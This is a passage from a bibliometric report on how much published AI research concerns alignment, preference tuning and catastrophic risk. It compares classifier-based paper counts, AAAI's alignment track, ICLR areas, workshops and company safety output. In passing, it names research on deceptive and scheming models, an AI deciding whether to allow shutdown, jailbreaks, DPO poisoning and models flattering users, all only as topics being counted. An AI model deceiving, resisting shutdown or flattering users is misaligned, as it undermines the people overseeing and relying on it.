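| Scheming and deception | 14 (0.6%) | 34 (1.5%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 (0.5%) | 55 (2.4%) |
| Model organisms (models given a flaw on purpose, for study) | 3 (0.1%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| Control (limiting the damage a model could do even if it is misaligned) | 2 (0.1%) | 9 (0.4%) |
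| Biorisk | 1 (under 0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| Other topics | 78 (3.6%) | 134 (5.8%) |
| Total | 2,182 | 2,328 |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%, compared with 101 papers, or 4.3%, in the tracker. Part of this difference is probably because the tracker has no category for general evaluations of harm, so its model may have classified some of those papers under dangerous capabilities. The tracker also includes 999 papers from 2026, when these topics may have been more popular.

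The separate shares for red-teaming and adversarial robustness differ greatly between the two columns, but together the two categories make up 25% of the papers in both. The models apparently differed in how they separated work on attacking a system from work on making it resistant to attack.

The similarity of the two breakdowns is only weak evidence that they are right. All 17 of the tracker's topics are also among Silva and Oduro's 19, and both teams used DeepSeek models from the same generation. The papers overlap too, since 57% of the tracker's safety papers come from conferences and years that both studies cover. If DeepSeek models tend to label papers as interpretability when a person would call them ordinary machine learning, both sets of results would have the same error. Gemma's labels are slightly better evidence. Gemma put papers in the same broad topic group as DeepSeek 85% of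 the time, although it had the same instructions and this figure includes ethics papers.

The two studies differ on the largest topic in the early years. In the tracker, adversarial robustness led from 2020 to 2022, before interpretability overtook it. In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability and closely related work made up 56% of safety papers in 2020. Silva and Oduro put work on the robustness of image classifiers in the reliability class, which may explain the difference. There were 34 safety papers in one study and 26 in the other in 2020, so a few borderline decisions could change the order.

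In Silva and Oduro's set of safety papers, 85% are from 2024 and 2025, so the topic shares for the whole set are roughly the shares of the growth. By this measure, alignment training accounts for a little under a fifth of the growth in safety papers, and interpretability for about a third.

The mix of safety papers changed as the field grew. Between 2020 and 2025, interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of the papers to 32.5%, while the groups that cover attacking, defending, training and testing models rose from 18% to 60%. Silva and Oduro connect this with the spread of chat models, which researchers could attack and constrain.

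There were 6 agent foundations papers in 2020 and 8 in 2025, but the topic's share fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the rest of the field grew. Silva and Oduro describe the topic as having almost disappeared, though there were 37 papers over the six years, or about six a year. Conference papers are also a poor guide to this kind of theory, which Kirchner and colleagues found mostly on the Alignment Forum.

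### What to divide by

Whether alignment training dominates depends on what one compares it with. The table gives its share of four different totals.

| Alignment training as a share of | Silva and Oduro | Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| All safety papers | 18% | 20% |
| Safety papers other than interpretability | 28% | 27% |
| Six topics closest to alignment in the narrow sense | 70% | 66% |

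The last row is a new calculation that combines each study's published counts for alignment training, scalable oversight, scheming, agent foundations, control and model organisms. Neither study groups these topics together. Silva and Oduro have 567 papers on these topics and the tracker has 696.

These topics belong together because they deal directly with whether a system has the goals its makers intended, or with what to do if it doesn't. Interpretability, attacks by outsiders, capability tests and policy can matter for that question, but they also serve many other purposes. Someone who understands "alignment" in this narrow sense and browses recent conference papers will mostly find work on training methods.

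The case against excluding interpretability papers is that interpretability researchers often hope to detect hidden goals, which is as close to alignment as anything on the list. If the group included all the interpretability papers, the share of alignment training would fall to 30% in Silva and Oduro's data and 34% in the tracker's. The figure of about two thirds is therefore correct under one reasonable definition, but it depends heavily on whether those papers are counted. Dönmez and Falenska's search of language research suggested a very rough figure of 42% for preference tuning, which is between the lower shares and two thirds.

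Alignment training is also broader than preference tuning, since it includes other ways of training a model to behave well, such as imitating good answers. In Silva and Oduro's list, alignment training is the only topic in the group "Capability Control & Unlearning", so it may include papers on making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Such papers would make the table overstate preference tuning. Preference-tuning papers outside the safety class would have the opposite effect.

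### Preference tuning outside the safety class

Both studies put a paper in the safety class only if safety is a substantial part of its subject. Suppose a paper introduces a variant of DPO that needs less memory, and its abstract reports only that judges prefer the new model's answers. A classifier could reasonably file it under general machine learning, even though it is preference tuning and its authors may well call it alignment.

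Preference tuning would be the majority only if the studies had missed many papers on it. Silva and Oduro count 398 papers on alignment training and 1,784 on other safety topics. Even if all 398 are about preference tuning, the studies would need to have missed another 1,386 for it to reach half of the enlarged total. The 990 safety candidates that failed the second stage may include some of these, but there are too few of them to make up the difference even if all are about preference tuning. If the studies missed as many preference tuning papers as they found, the share would rise from 18% to 31%.

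Topic counts give some idea of how many papers are about preference tuning. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grouped 104,482 papers from 22 conferences by the similarity of their titles and abstracts, then used a language model to name the more than 300 resulting topics. One of them, "preference alignment", had passed 200 papers a year by 2025. Because the grouping doesn't account for motive, this topic should also include DPO papers written without safety in mind.

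For comparison, if alignment training had its usual 18.2% share in 2025, Silva and Oduro would have about 230 papers on it that year. Both numbers are about 1.1% of the papers in their respective collections, which suggests that the safety class does not leave out most preference-tuning papers. But 200 is a minimum, and Xue and colleagues' collection for 2025 is incomplete. Its 7,269 papers from five machine learning conferences are only slightly more than ICML and ICLR published together, so NeurIPS is probably missing. Their method also assigns each paper only one topic, so a paper on tuning an image generator to human preferences could easily be in an image cluster.

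*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, based on a Google Scholar search. It sorts alignment research on language models into four groups, using a list of search phrases for each. The first group, whose phrases include "RLHF", "Direct Preference Optimization", "Reward Modeling" and "Instruction Tuning", made up 82.9% of the total by 2025. The other three cover trade-offs between objectives, disagreement about values, and interaction with users.

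This is a share of the results from four searches, none of which covers interpretability, deception or loss of control, so the denominator leaves out most of what the other two studies call safety. The first list is also too broad, because instruction tuning can consist entirely of imitating good answers, without using preferences. Google Scholar searches full texts, so a paper can match just by mentioning that someone else trained a model with RLHF. Bao and colleagues write that their 2025 data stop in January, but in the smaller groups they report three to four times as many papers for 2025 as for 2022. One month is unlikely to have produced that many, so the totals may be cumulative.

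Bao and colleagues' search suggests that standard preference tuning gets far more attention than research on cases where values conflict or a request is ambiguous. They want more of this research, and they argue that standard preference tuning handles such cases badly because it reduces many values to a single score. Their search gives no evidence about the balance between preference tuning and catastrophic risk.

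Counts of reinforcement learning papers are an even less direct measure of preference tuning. Khanbayov and Kurban found that these papers rose from about 138 in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025 at five conferences, and they suggest that RLHF and related methods produced part of the increase. But many of the papers are about robots or games, and the count may miss work on DPO, which doesn't use reinforcement learning.

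RLHF's popularity has also changed. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 13,388 preprints that had attracted votes on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers. In mid-2024, about 25% of the reinforcement-learning papers mentioned RLHF. By early 2025, about 65% mentioned GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method in which a model writes several answers to a question and learns from those that score above the group's average. Papers on "verifiable rewards" also became common. In that approach, a program checks the answer, for example by running the model's code, so nobody has to say which answer they prefer.

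Du and colleagues see this as a clear turn from preference-based to verifiable-reward training. The keywords don't separate the two perfectly, since GRPO can also use scores from a reward model trained on human preferences. Their sample covers perhaps 2–3% of all preprints, and voters on such a site probably favour whatever is new. The number of RLHF papers could also have risen even as their share fell. Still, as RLHF's share declined, the share of safety papers in the tracker kept rising, from 6.1% of accepted papers in 2025 to 8.3% in 2026. That would be surprising if preference tuning were the main source of the growth.

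None of these counts is good enough for a precise estimate, but they are more consistent with a share of between a fifth and a third of safety research (including preference-tuning papers outside the safety class) than with a majority.

### Catastrophic risk outside the four topics

Silva and Oduro count 28 papers on catastrophic risk, or 1.3% of the 2,182 safety papers. This count includes only papers whose main topic is control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biorisk. Under their narrow definition of safety, all 2,182 papers have some connection to catastrophic risk.

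Scalable oversight is a strong candidate for inclusion because it aims to let people supervise systems that can do things people can't check, which is a standard worry about very capable AI. Adding this topic alone raises the count from 28 to 141, a share of 6.5%. Adding agent foundations and model organisms as well raises the share to 8.3%. The equivalent share in the tracker is 12.8%.

Interpretability makes a much bigger difference. Counting all of it as catastrophic-risk research brings the total to 43% in Silva and Oduro's data and 41% in the tracker's. These figures certainly overstate how much of the research is motivated by catastrophic risk. Silva and Oduro's safety class includes general interpretability research, even on toy models, and plenty of people do such work out of scientific curiosity. Also, 37% of the safety abstracts describe no harm.

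An abstract is weak evidence of motive, though. Someone who hopes to catch deceptive models may write only about a better way to find features inside a network, because that is what the paper found. The tracker also searched affiliations and acknowledgments for links to safety organizations or funders. If the papers with such links were exactly the ones motivated by catastrophic risk, the share would be about 26%. But companies on the list also do product research, and researchers without such links may share the concern, so this is only a rough indication that the true share is well above 1.3% and well below 43%.

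Assigning each paper a single main topic also hides some relevant work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested whether AI agents could devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery of users and vulnerability to jailbreaks. A classifier that must choose one main topic would probably pick alignment training, the paper's method, over deception, one of its targets. Silva and Oduro's model recorded a second topic for some papers, but their published breakdown uses only the first. Counting both would show how often alignment training is aimed at scheming or loss of control.

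Their choice of tracks may also lower the figure, because they excluded the datasets-and-benchmarks track, a natural place to submit a new test for dangerous capabilities. Red-teaming papers are hard to classify, because the same attack can get a model to explain how to make a weapon, which concerns catastrophic misuse, or to produce insults, which does not.

The growth may not divide cleanly between preference tuning and catastrophic risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that splitting safety into near-term and existential problems oversimplifies the research, because ideas such as robustness, or building agents that accept correction, apply to both. In their review, they sorted papers by the type of risk addressed. One of their examples of work on "lack of control enforcement" is a method for training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which others would call preference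 tuning.

### The argument behind the 1.3% figure

Silva and Oduro argue that AI cannot be safe while the field leaves anti-Blackness unaddressed. They use the safety literature to examine whose harm counts, not to measure the growth of alignment research. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who criticizes Western thought for treating the white, bourgeois man as representative of all human beings. In their view, the field distinguishes catastrophe from bias by who suffers the harm, not by how severe it is. The 1.3% figure adds to this criticism because it suggests that safety researchers rarely study even the catastrophes they cite to justify their priorities.

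Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities. About 11% mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The researchers stated in advance what would count against their expectations, such as a rise in race-focused research at the main conferences alongside safety research.

The classification may produce much of this result, because the model had to put most papers on social bias in language models in the ethics class, which left few for the safety class. Silva and Oduro acknowledge the problem and add measures that don't depend on the class. They found 254 papers focused on race, only 3 of which describe the racial harm in safety terms. Some of the others are about harm caused by safety measures, such as toxicity filters that work badly for speakers of African American English. The classification doesn't explain those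 cases, although a division of labour between two research communities might. More than half of the 254 papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, where authors would naturally use the vocabulary of ethics.

One could also reply that human extinction would kill everyone, including the people whom discrimination harms now, so work to prevent it already serves them. Silva and Oduro answer that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it, and that anti-Blackness, which was used to justify slavery and colonialism, meets any fair definition. Counting papers can't settle that disagreement. But the reply is somewhat weaker if few safety papers do much to prevent extinction, so the accuracy of the 1.3% figure matters to both sides.

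Some people who worry about catastrophic risk think only a small share of the research is useful. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, by a former trader new to the field, draws on a database of nearly 4,000 papers. The database began with about 350 papers and expanded to papers that cited at least three of them, which a language model then screened. The author judged that most were not substantive and blamed academic careers, which reward novel and well-cited papers whether or not they reduce the danger. This is one person's impression, not the result of a systematic test. Still, neither topic breakdown measures usefulness, and a paper on ordinary preference tuning can turn out to matter more than one on scheming.

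## Conference tracks, submission areas and workshops named for alignment

Organizers choose the names of tracks, submission areas and workshops, while authors choose the words in their titles and abstracts. A new name can prompt new research, but it can also collect papers that people would have written anyway and submitted under another heading. AAAI's special track on AI Alignment is the best example to study because its full lists of papers for 2025 and 2026 are public.

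### AAAI's track and its predecessors

AAAI first held the track at its conference in early 2025. The call for papers explains that the goals and actions of increasingly capable AI systems must match human values, which requires understanding the risks and finding ways to reduce them. The organizers wanted these problems to rank "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". They listed eight topics:

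- value alignment and reward modelling: how to model people's varied preferences and make systems match them
- scalable oversight and control: how to supervise and control systems as they become more capable
- robustness and security: how to build systems that work in new or hostile conditions, including when somebody tries to misuse them
- interpretability: how to explain a model's workings to different groups of people
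- governance: which policies would spread the benefits of AI widely and its risks fairly
- superintelligence: how to control systems that surpass people in some respects
- evaluation: how to test whether models are safe and whether alignment methods work
- participation: how to involve the people whom AI affects in choosing its values

"Alignment" here means roughly what ETO and others call AI safety, with governance added. Only the first topic is close to preference tuning. A paper on fooling an image classifier fits the call, even if its authors wouldn't describe it as alignment work.

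AAAI's alignment track seems to have replaced an older one. AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* announced a track for 2023 with nine topics, including safe learning, formal methods, and robustness against perturbations. For 2024, AAAI renamed the track "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI" (SRRAI) and added interpretability, fairness, and problems specific to generative AI, such as hallucination and toxic output. Neither call mentions alignment, human values or preferences. The 2025 call does not mention the older track by name, but its paragraph on submission limits still has "SRRAI" where the alignment track's initials should be.

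When the name changed, all five chairs were also new, and two of them worked at Anthropic. The new call listed reward modelling, governance and superintelligence, which had no counterpart in the 2024 call.

AAAI (2025) kept the same eight topics in the 2026 call, which prompted Liberman's word counts on Language Log. For 2027, AAAI (2026) expanded the list to ten. The new topics are human–AI interaction, which includes manipulation and emotional reliance, and the combined effects of many AI systems on society. AAAI also replaced "superintelligence" with "recursive self-improvement and automated AI research", although the description still mentions systems that may surpass human intelligence. Authors can choose from 22 keywords, up from 12. AAAI now describes alignment as one of the conference's three technical tracks, along with the main track and AI for social impact.

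### Sorting the papers of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 contents list from AAAI (2025) has 66 papers. The 2026 page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists 106 (*40th AAAI 2026*, 2026).

The table puts each of the 172 papers in one category, based only on the main subject of its title. If two categories fit equally well, the paper goes in the one higher in the table, so *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* counts as a paper on attacks.

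| Category | What the title is about | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | switching off an AI, supervising a model stronger than its supervisor, or deceptive and scheming models | 3 (5%) | 5 (5%) |
| Verification and robustness | proofs, guarantees and constraints, or resistance to noise, faults and changed conditions | 7 (11%) | 7 (7%) |
| Attacks and defences | attacks, misuse, privacy, or safeguards against harmful output | 21 (32%) | 26 (25%) |
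| Preference tuning | learning from preferences or human feedback, including reward models, RLHF and DPO | 9 (14%) | 11 (10%) |
| Interpretability | explaining a model or examining its internal workings | 4 (6%) | 8 (8%) |
| Fairness and ethics | bias, fairness, morals, culture, or differences in people's values | 5 (8%) | 12 (11%) |
| Other | everything else | 17 (26%) | 37 (35%) |
| Total | | 66 | 106 |

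Attacks and defences are the largest named category in both years. Many of these papers are about jailbreaks, but one from 2025 deals with electromagnetic interference that disrupts self-driving cars.

*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* is a typical preference-tuning paper. The count of nine for 2025 is probably too low, because some titles don't name the method. Three papers in the "other" category, including *Align-Pro*, describe ways of aligning a language model without mentioning preferences, and two of the papers on attacks involve preference optimization. Adding all five gives 14 papers, or 21%, close to the 18% of main-track safety papers that Silva and Oduro put under alignment training.

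The paper most clearly about catastrophic risk is *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. An off-switch game is a mathematical model in which an AI must decide whether to let a person turn it off, and in this version neither has all the relevant information. The other two papers from 2025 are about weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. Researchers use this to stand in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The five from 2026 include two on scalable oversight and a test of language models' ability to deceive. Although "superintelligence" was one of the eight topics, the word doesn't appear in any of the 172 titles.

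*Risk Controlled Image Retrieval* is in the verification category because its title suggests a method for limiting errors in image search. It fits reasonably well in a track that covers robustness, but it has little to do with human intentions or values. The "other" category has stranger examples. The 2025 list includes a study of exam questions written with AI help, and the 2026 list includes a benchmark for Chinese essays and a test of how well models perceive colour. But the category also contains papers directly about alignment, such as *The Alignment Game* and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, which are too general for the other headings.

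Titles are weak evidence, and another reader would put some of these papers in different categories. Reading the abstracts would probably shrink the "other" category the most, and might move some jailbreak papers into the catastrophic risk category.

### How many titles contain "align"

In 2025, 19 of the 66 titles (29%) contain "align" in some form, including "misalignment" and "aligned". In 2026, 40 of the 106 (38%) do. The increase may be due to chance, because with so few papers a gap at least this large would occur nearly a quarter of the time even if authors' habits had not changed.

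The track offers an unusual test of keyword searches, because authors chose to submit these papers as alignment research and reviewers accepted them. If every paper in the track counts as alignment research, a title search for "align" finds only 29% of them in 2025 and 38% in 2026. Over both years, the search finds 10 of the 20 papers on preference tuning but only 2 of the 8 on catastrophic risk. It misses the paper on the off-switch game, a topic very close to the original concern of alignment research. Eight papers are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is consistent with the earlier suspicion that searching for this vocabulary over-represents preference tuning.

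Papers in AAAI's alignment track also use the word in its other senses. One title from 2025 refers to "multimodal alignment", and another from 2026 proposes a "Shape-Realism Alignment Metric" for judging three-dimensional shapes. Someone who limited a search to this track would still have to read the results to see which sense each paper uses.

### How fast the track grew

The number of papers in the alignment track rose by 61% between 2025 and 2026, but AAAI as a whole was also growing quickly. AAAI (2026) reports nearly 29,000 submissions to the main track for 2026. About 23,000 remained after compliance checks, almost twice as many as AAAI reviewed for 2025. AAAI (2026) gives no separate submission figure for the alignment track, so it is unclear whether the track received many more submissions or accepted a larger share of them.

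Page counts in the proceedings allow a rough comparison of published work. According to AAAI (2025), the 2025 alignment volume has 586 pages, and its first paper starts on page 27,188. In 2026 the track ran from page 37,204 to page 38,182, which is 979 pages. If the numbering starts at the first main-track volume and continues without gaps, main-track pages increased by 37% and alignment-track pages by 67%, so the alignment track grew from 2.2% to 2.6% of the main track's size. This growth relative to the conference is much smaller than the 61% suggests, and two editions can't establish a trend.

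### Submission areas at ICLR and NeurIPS

ICLR has no alignment track, but authors choose a primary area for each paper when they submit it. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), a study of peer reviews written with the help of language models, lists 535 ICLR 2024 papers in the area "Societal Considerations including Fairness, Safety, Privacy". By the 2025 edition, the area was called "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations", according to *InnoEval* (2026), a study of how to evaluate research ideas automatically.

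ICLR's official calls for papers don't show this change. The 2025 call still lists "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy", and the 2026 and 2027 calls use the same wording. A search of the calls alone would therefore miss ICLR's adoption of "alignment".

Adding "alignment" to the area's name seems to have had little effect on its share of submissions. In 2024, the old area had about 7.4% of ICLR's 7,262 submissions, a total calculated from the 11,603 submissions in 2025 and the reported increase of 4,341 over the year before (ICLR, 2025). In 2026, the renamed area had about 7.7%, based on an unofficial tally of 1,512 papers in the area and a total of 19,525 submissions (ICLR, 2026). Submissions to the area and to the whole conference both almost tripled between 2024 and 2026.

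By contrast, in the AI Safety Research Tracker, the safety share of accepted papers at the three big conferences rose from 4.2% to 8.3% over the same period. There are at least two possible explanations for the difference. The area also covers fairness and privacy, and a fall in their share could have offset a rise in alignment papers. Many safety papers also go to other areas. ICLR has a separate area for interpretability, the tracker's largest safety topic. In 2025 it also had one for "foundation or frontier models, including LLMs", a natural choice for a paper on DPO. That area received the most submissions in 2026, about a fifth of the total, according to the unofficial tally.

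ICLR's alignment area is a poor measure of alignment research. Its 2026 submissions include one on attacking image-compression software and another on training a shared model without collecting users' private data. Neither is about AI alignment, although both fit under safety or privacy. A chart of papers in the area would include more than a thousand papers on very mixed topics.

NeurIPS had not used "alignment" in the name of its closest submission area by 2025. *InnoEval* lists that area's examples as safety, fairness, interpretability, human–AI interaction, privacy and strategic behaviour. A researcher could therefore submit a preference-tuning paper under an area with "alignment" in its name at ICLR, but not at NeurIPS. Comparing the two conferences by area name would show a difference between their submission forms rather than their research.

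### Workshops

ICLR's 2025 programme had two workshops with "alignment" in their titles, "Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment" and the "Second Workshop on Representational Alignment" (Sui, Alquier and colleagues, *Workshops at ICLR 2025*). ICLR 2026 had at least two, "Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems" and a new edition of the workshop on representational alignment, which Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker lists in *Re-Align Workshop @ ICLR 2026*. *Human Alignment in AI Decision-Making Systems* was a workshop at a 2025 IEEE conference on AI.

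| Year | Workshop | Conference | Main sense of "alignment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment | ICLR | people and AI systems adapting to each other |
| 2025 | Second Workshop on Representational Alignment | ICLR | similarity between internal representations |
| 2025 | Human Alignment in AI Decision-Making Systems | IEEE | matching people's values and decisions, and earning their trust |
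| 2026 | Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems | ICLR | training methods, examined for fairness |
| 2026 | Workshop on Representational Alignment | ICLR | similarity between internal representations |

Two of the five use the representational sense, which people counting AI alignment research normally try to exclude. But the boundary between the two senses is becoming less clear. The 2026 edition focused on uses of representational alignment, such as steering a model's behaviour, which is also a goal of safety research. The events site that lists it tags it simply as "alignment".

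None of the five titles mentions catastrophic risk, and only the title of the fairness workshop refers to training methods. Workshops on the dangers of AI often use other words in their titles. A title search for "alignment" would miss "Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond" at ICLR 2026, for example. It would also miss the Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop at the same conference, which listed "epistemic alignment between humans and machines" among its topics.

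In total, ICLR accepted 20 workshops in 2024 and 40 in 2025, mainly because it expanded the programme to two days. Proposals rose by 18%, from 103 to 122, so the acceptance rate increased from 19% to 33%. The number of alignment workshops would therefore probably have doubled even if the topic had become no more popular. The two alignment workshops in 2025 made up 5% of the programme.

ICLR received 151 workshop proposals in 2026, 135 of them valid, but the number of rooms kept the number of workshops at 40. The chairs also tried to avoid heavy repetition of topics, so a surge of interest in alignment could produce ten proposals but only two or three workshops. The number of alignment proposals would be a better measure of demand, but ICLR's summaries give only the total for all topics.

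### How a new category changes the labels

A new conference track can increase the number of alignment papers without any change in what researchers study. For a paper proving that small changes to an image cannot fool a neural network, the obvious choice at AAAI in 2023 would have been the track on safe and robust AI, or the main track. In 2025 the same paper could be submitted to the alignment track.

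Perhaps half of the papers in the 2025 alignment track were on subjects that already had a place at the conference. Of the track's 66 papers, 32 were about attacks and defences, verification and robustness, or interpretability. Most of these would have fitted the 2024 call for safe, robust and responsible AI, which covered robustness, formal methods, explanation and the security of generative models. Some of the fairness papers would have fitted too.

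The timing also suggests relabelling. AAAI opened its submission site for the 2025 conference on 8 July 2024, and full papers were due on 15 August. Some authors may have heard about the track earlier, but few could have started and finished a project because of it. Authors had a year to plan for the 2026 conference, so if the track has led people to take up alignment research, the effect should be larger from 2026 onwards. However, the share of papers on preference tuning and catastrophic risk, the topics most specific to alignment, did not rise between 2025 and 2026.

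Under AAAI's review criteria, reviewers consider whether a paper addresses a central problem of safe AI aligned with human values, and whether the author places it within the field of AI alignment. An author with a paper on robustness therefore has good reason to mention alignment in the abstract and cite earlier alignment papers. A keyword search would then find the paper even if the search ignored the track's name. Of the 2025 titles, 71% don't contain "align", which suggests that authors seldom changed their titles in this way, but they may have changed their abstracts more often.

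The arrangements for 2027 made it easier to move a finished paper to the alignment track. Full papers for that track were due on 21 August 2026, more than three weeks after the 28 July deadline in AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI for Social Impact*. AAAI does not transfer papers between the main track and the alignment track, but it told authors who wanted to switch from the main track to withdraw their paper and submit it again. The review process may also have appealed to authors, because the main track rejects some papers after a first phase and the 2027 timetable for the alignment track has no such stage. Nobody has published figures on how many authors switched.

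In 2025 and 2026, each author could submit at most ten papers to the main track and the special tracks combined. The alignment track therefore did not let prolific authors submit more papers overall, and a paper they submitted to it could mean one fewer in the main track.

Relabelling can even make a count fall. If Silva and Oduro counted only main-track papers, a safety paper that moved from AAAI's main track to its alignment track would disappear from their data, while someone counting papers by track name would record the same move as growth. The effect on Silva and Oduro's totals is probably small, because 66 papers are few compared with the 1,282 safety papers they found for 2025, but it matters more when comparing AAAI with other conferences.

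The track may still have had an effect. The organizers set out to draw attention to alignment, and a recognized place to publish can help a doctoral student persuade a supervisor that the subject is worth working on. It can also bring together researchers on robustness, ethics and preference tuning who would otherwise attend different sessions. These effects would appear slowly, mostly in what people choose to study next.

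Three comparisons could separate new research from new labels. The first is to apply the same sorting rule to the papers in AAAI's 2024 track and see how the mix changed when the track's name did. The second is to check whether papers on robustness and interpretability became rarer in AAAI's main track after the alignment track opened, which would suggest that they had moved to the alignment track. The third is to compare the titles and abstracts of preprints with those of the published versions, which would show how often authors who post a preprint before submitting later add the word "alignment".

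## What paper counts show about research effort

When a robustness paper moves to a track named for alignment, the number of alignment papers rises without any extra research. Measuring research effort would require knowing how much staff time, money and computing go into the work. Nobody has complete figures on these for AI safety, so people often use paper counts instead. Publications by AI companies are a good test of whether paper counts reflect effort, because these companies employ many safety researchers but keep much of their research private.

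### Safety papers from five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the generative AI papers of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with those of six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). It found 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them, about 12%, as research on safety and reliability.

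Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. It contained nothing from Anthropic, so a count based on it alone would have shown no research from the company. Strauss and colleagues therefore also collected papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

The study identified safety papers in two steps. A paper first needed at least one word from a list that included "alignment", "safety" and "bias", but also "control", "evaluation" and "testing". About half the papers passed. An OpenAI model then checked their titles and abstracts and rejected most of these papers. The study names three different models for this check in different places and gives no error rate.

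The model put each safety paper in one of eight categories:

- alignment before deployment: making a system act in line with human values, expectations and intentions
- testing and evaluation: measuring what a model can do and where it fails
- interpretability and transparency
- ethics and bias
- privacy and security
- the safety of AI agents, alone or in groups
- policy and governance
- risks after deployment, such as products that are addictive, manipulative or too eager to agree with the user

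Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, while most research on ethics and bias came from universities. But the alignment category includes both making a model "functional, helpful, and harmless", which describes ordinary preference tuning, and research on deception and power-seeking. Its growth therefore can't show whether companies were doing more catastrophic-risk research or mainly improving their chatbots.

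Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper and half the citations. An author with several affiliations counts for only one institution, with preference given to the eleven in the study. This reduces the 1,178 safety papers to 693, of which 255 belong to the companies and 438 to the universities. By this measure, safety makes up about 17% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. (Strauss and colleagues give 16% for the companies, but their totals imply slightly more.)

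Dividing the credit shows who wrote the papers, but not how much work they took. A paper by two people at OpenAI and a paper by fifty people there both count as one.

A single missing paper can distort citation counts. The companies averaged 78 citations per paper and the universities 22, which Strauss and colleagues see as a sign of the companies' influence. But their data seem to lack Ouyang and colleagues' paper on RLHF, which had about 13,000 citations. Adding it would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three quarters.

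Strauss and colleagues mainly conclude that companies neglect the risks of AI in everyday use. Using keyword searches, they found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion. They blame commercial incentives and a focus on existential risk that makes the model itself seem the main source of danger.

The figures from Strauss and colleagues are good evidence that the public knows little about these risks, but weaker evidence that companies make little effort to study them. A team that monitors a chatbot for manipulation every day might never write a paper. As Strauss and colleagues point out, companies keep detailed records of how people use their products and have legal and competitive reasons not to publish the problems they find.

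Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They mention reports that DeepMind publishes less to protect its competitive position, and note its shift from pure research towards the Gemini product. If so, DeepMind published fewer papers while it was working harder than ever on AI. But the data also show declines at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, even though Xia and colleagues found that language-model papers at conferences nearly doubled that year. Some of the apparent fall may therefore come from gaps in the database.

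### Why safety's share of publications can mislead

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, examined how safety's share of three companies' publications had changed. Finke used 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A Gemini model used only each item's title to estimate the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety research if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a curve to each company's results.

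The share of safety research rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke was surprised by the fall at Anthropic, which has a reputation for caring about safety, but warned that the measure might have little to do with the companies' real priorities. For example, Anthropic's product teams may have begun to post more.

One commenter on a cross-posted version also pointed out that the analysis had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where much of its safety work appears. Another said that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models, which lowers the safety share of its publications. The same commenter's main objection was that companies rarely publish research that would improve their best models, so public data cannot show how they divide their work on those models.

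A simple formula shows how large this effect could be. If safety makes up a share s of a company's projects, and the company publishes a fraction p of its safety projects and a fraction q of the others, then safety's share of publications is

sp / [sp + (1 − s)q].

Suppose a tenth of a company's research projects are about safety, and it publishes 80% of those but only 10% of the rest. Safety then makes up 47% of its publications. If the company starts publishing only 5% of its other projects, the figure rises to 64%, even though it is doing no more safety research than before.

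Staff figures also suggest that publications make companies look more focused on safety than they are. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*. That is 3.4% of staff, compared with 17% of papers in Strauss and colleagues' data.

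The two percentages aren't directly comparable. The employees include people in sales and other jobs that produce no papers, the sets of companies differ, and Mentat notes that the column does not define a safety role. A fair comparison would need the share of research staff who work on safety at the same companies.

### How papers can grow faster than effort

Selective publication is one reason paper counts don't match research effort. Another is that some safety work never becomes a paper. Before releasing a model, a company may spend months testing it and then describe the results in a system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Strauss and colleagues left system cards out of their count.

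Papers also vary greatly in how much work they take. A paper that tests a new jailbreak on existing models can take a small team a few weeks, while another may require dozens of people and an expensive training run. Finke suggests weighting papers by their number of authors, which would help but would give too much weight to papers that list many people who each contributed a little.

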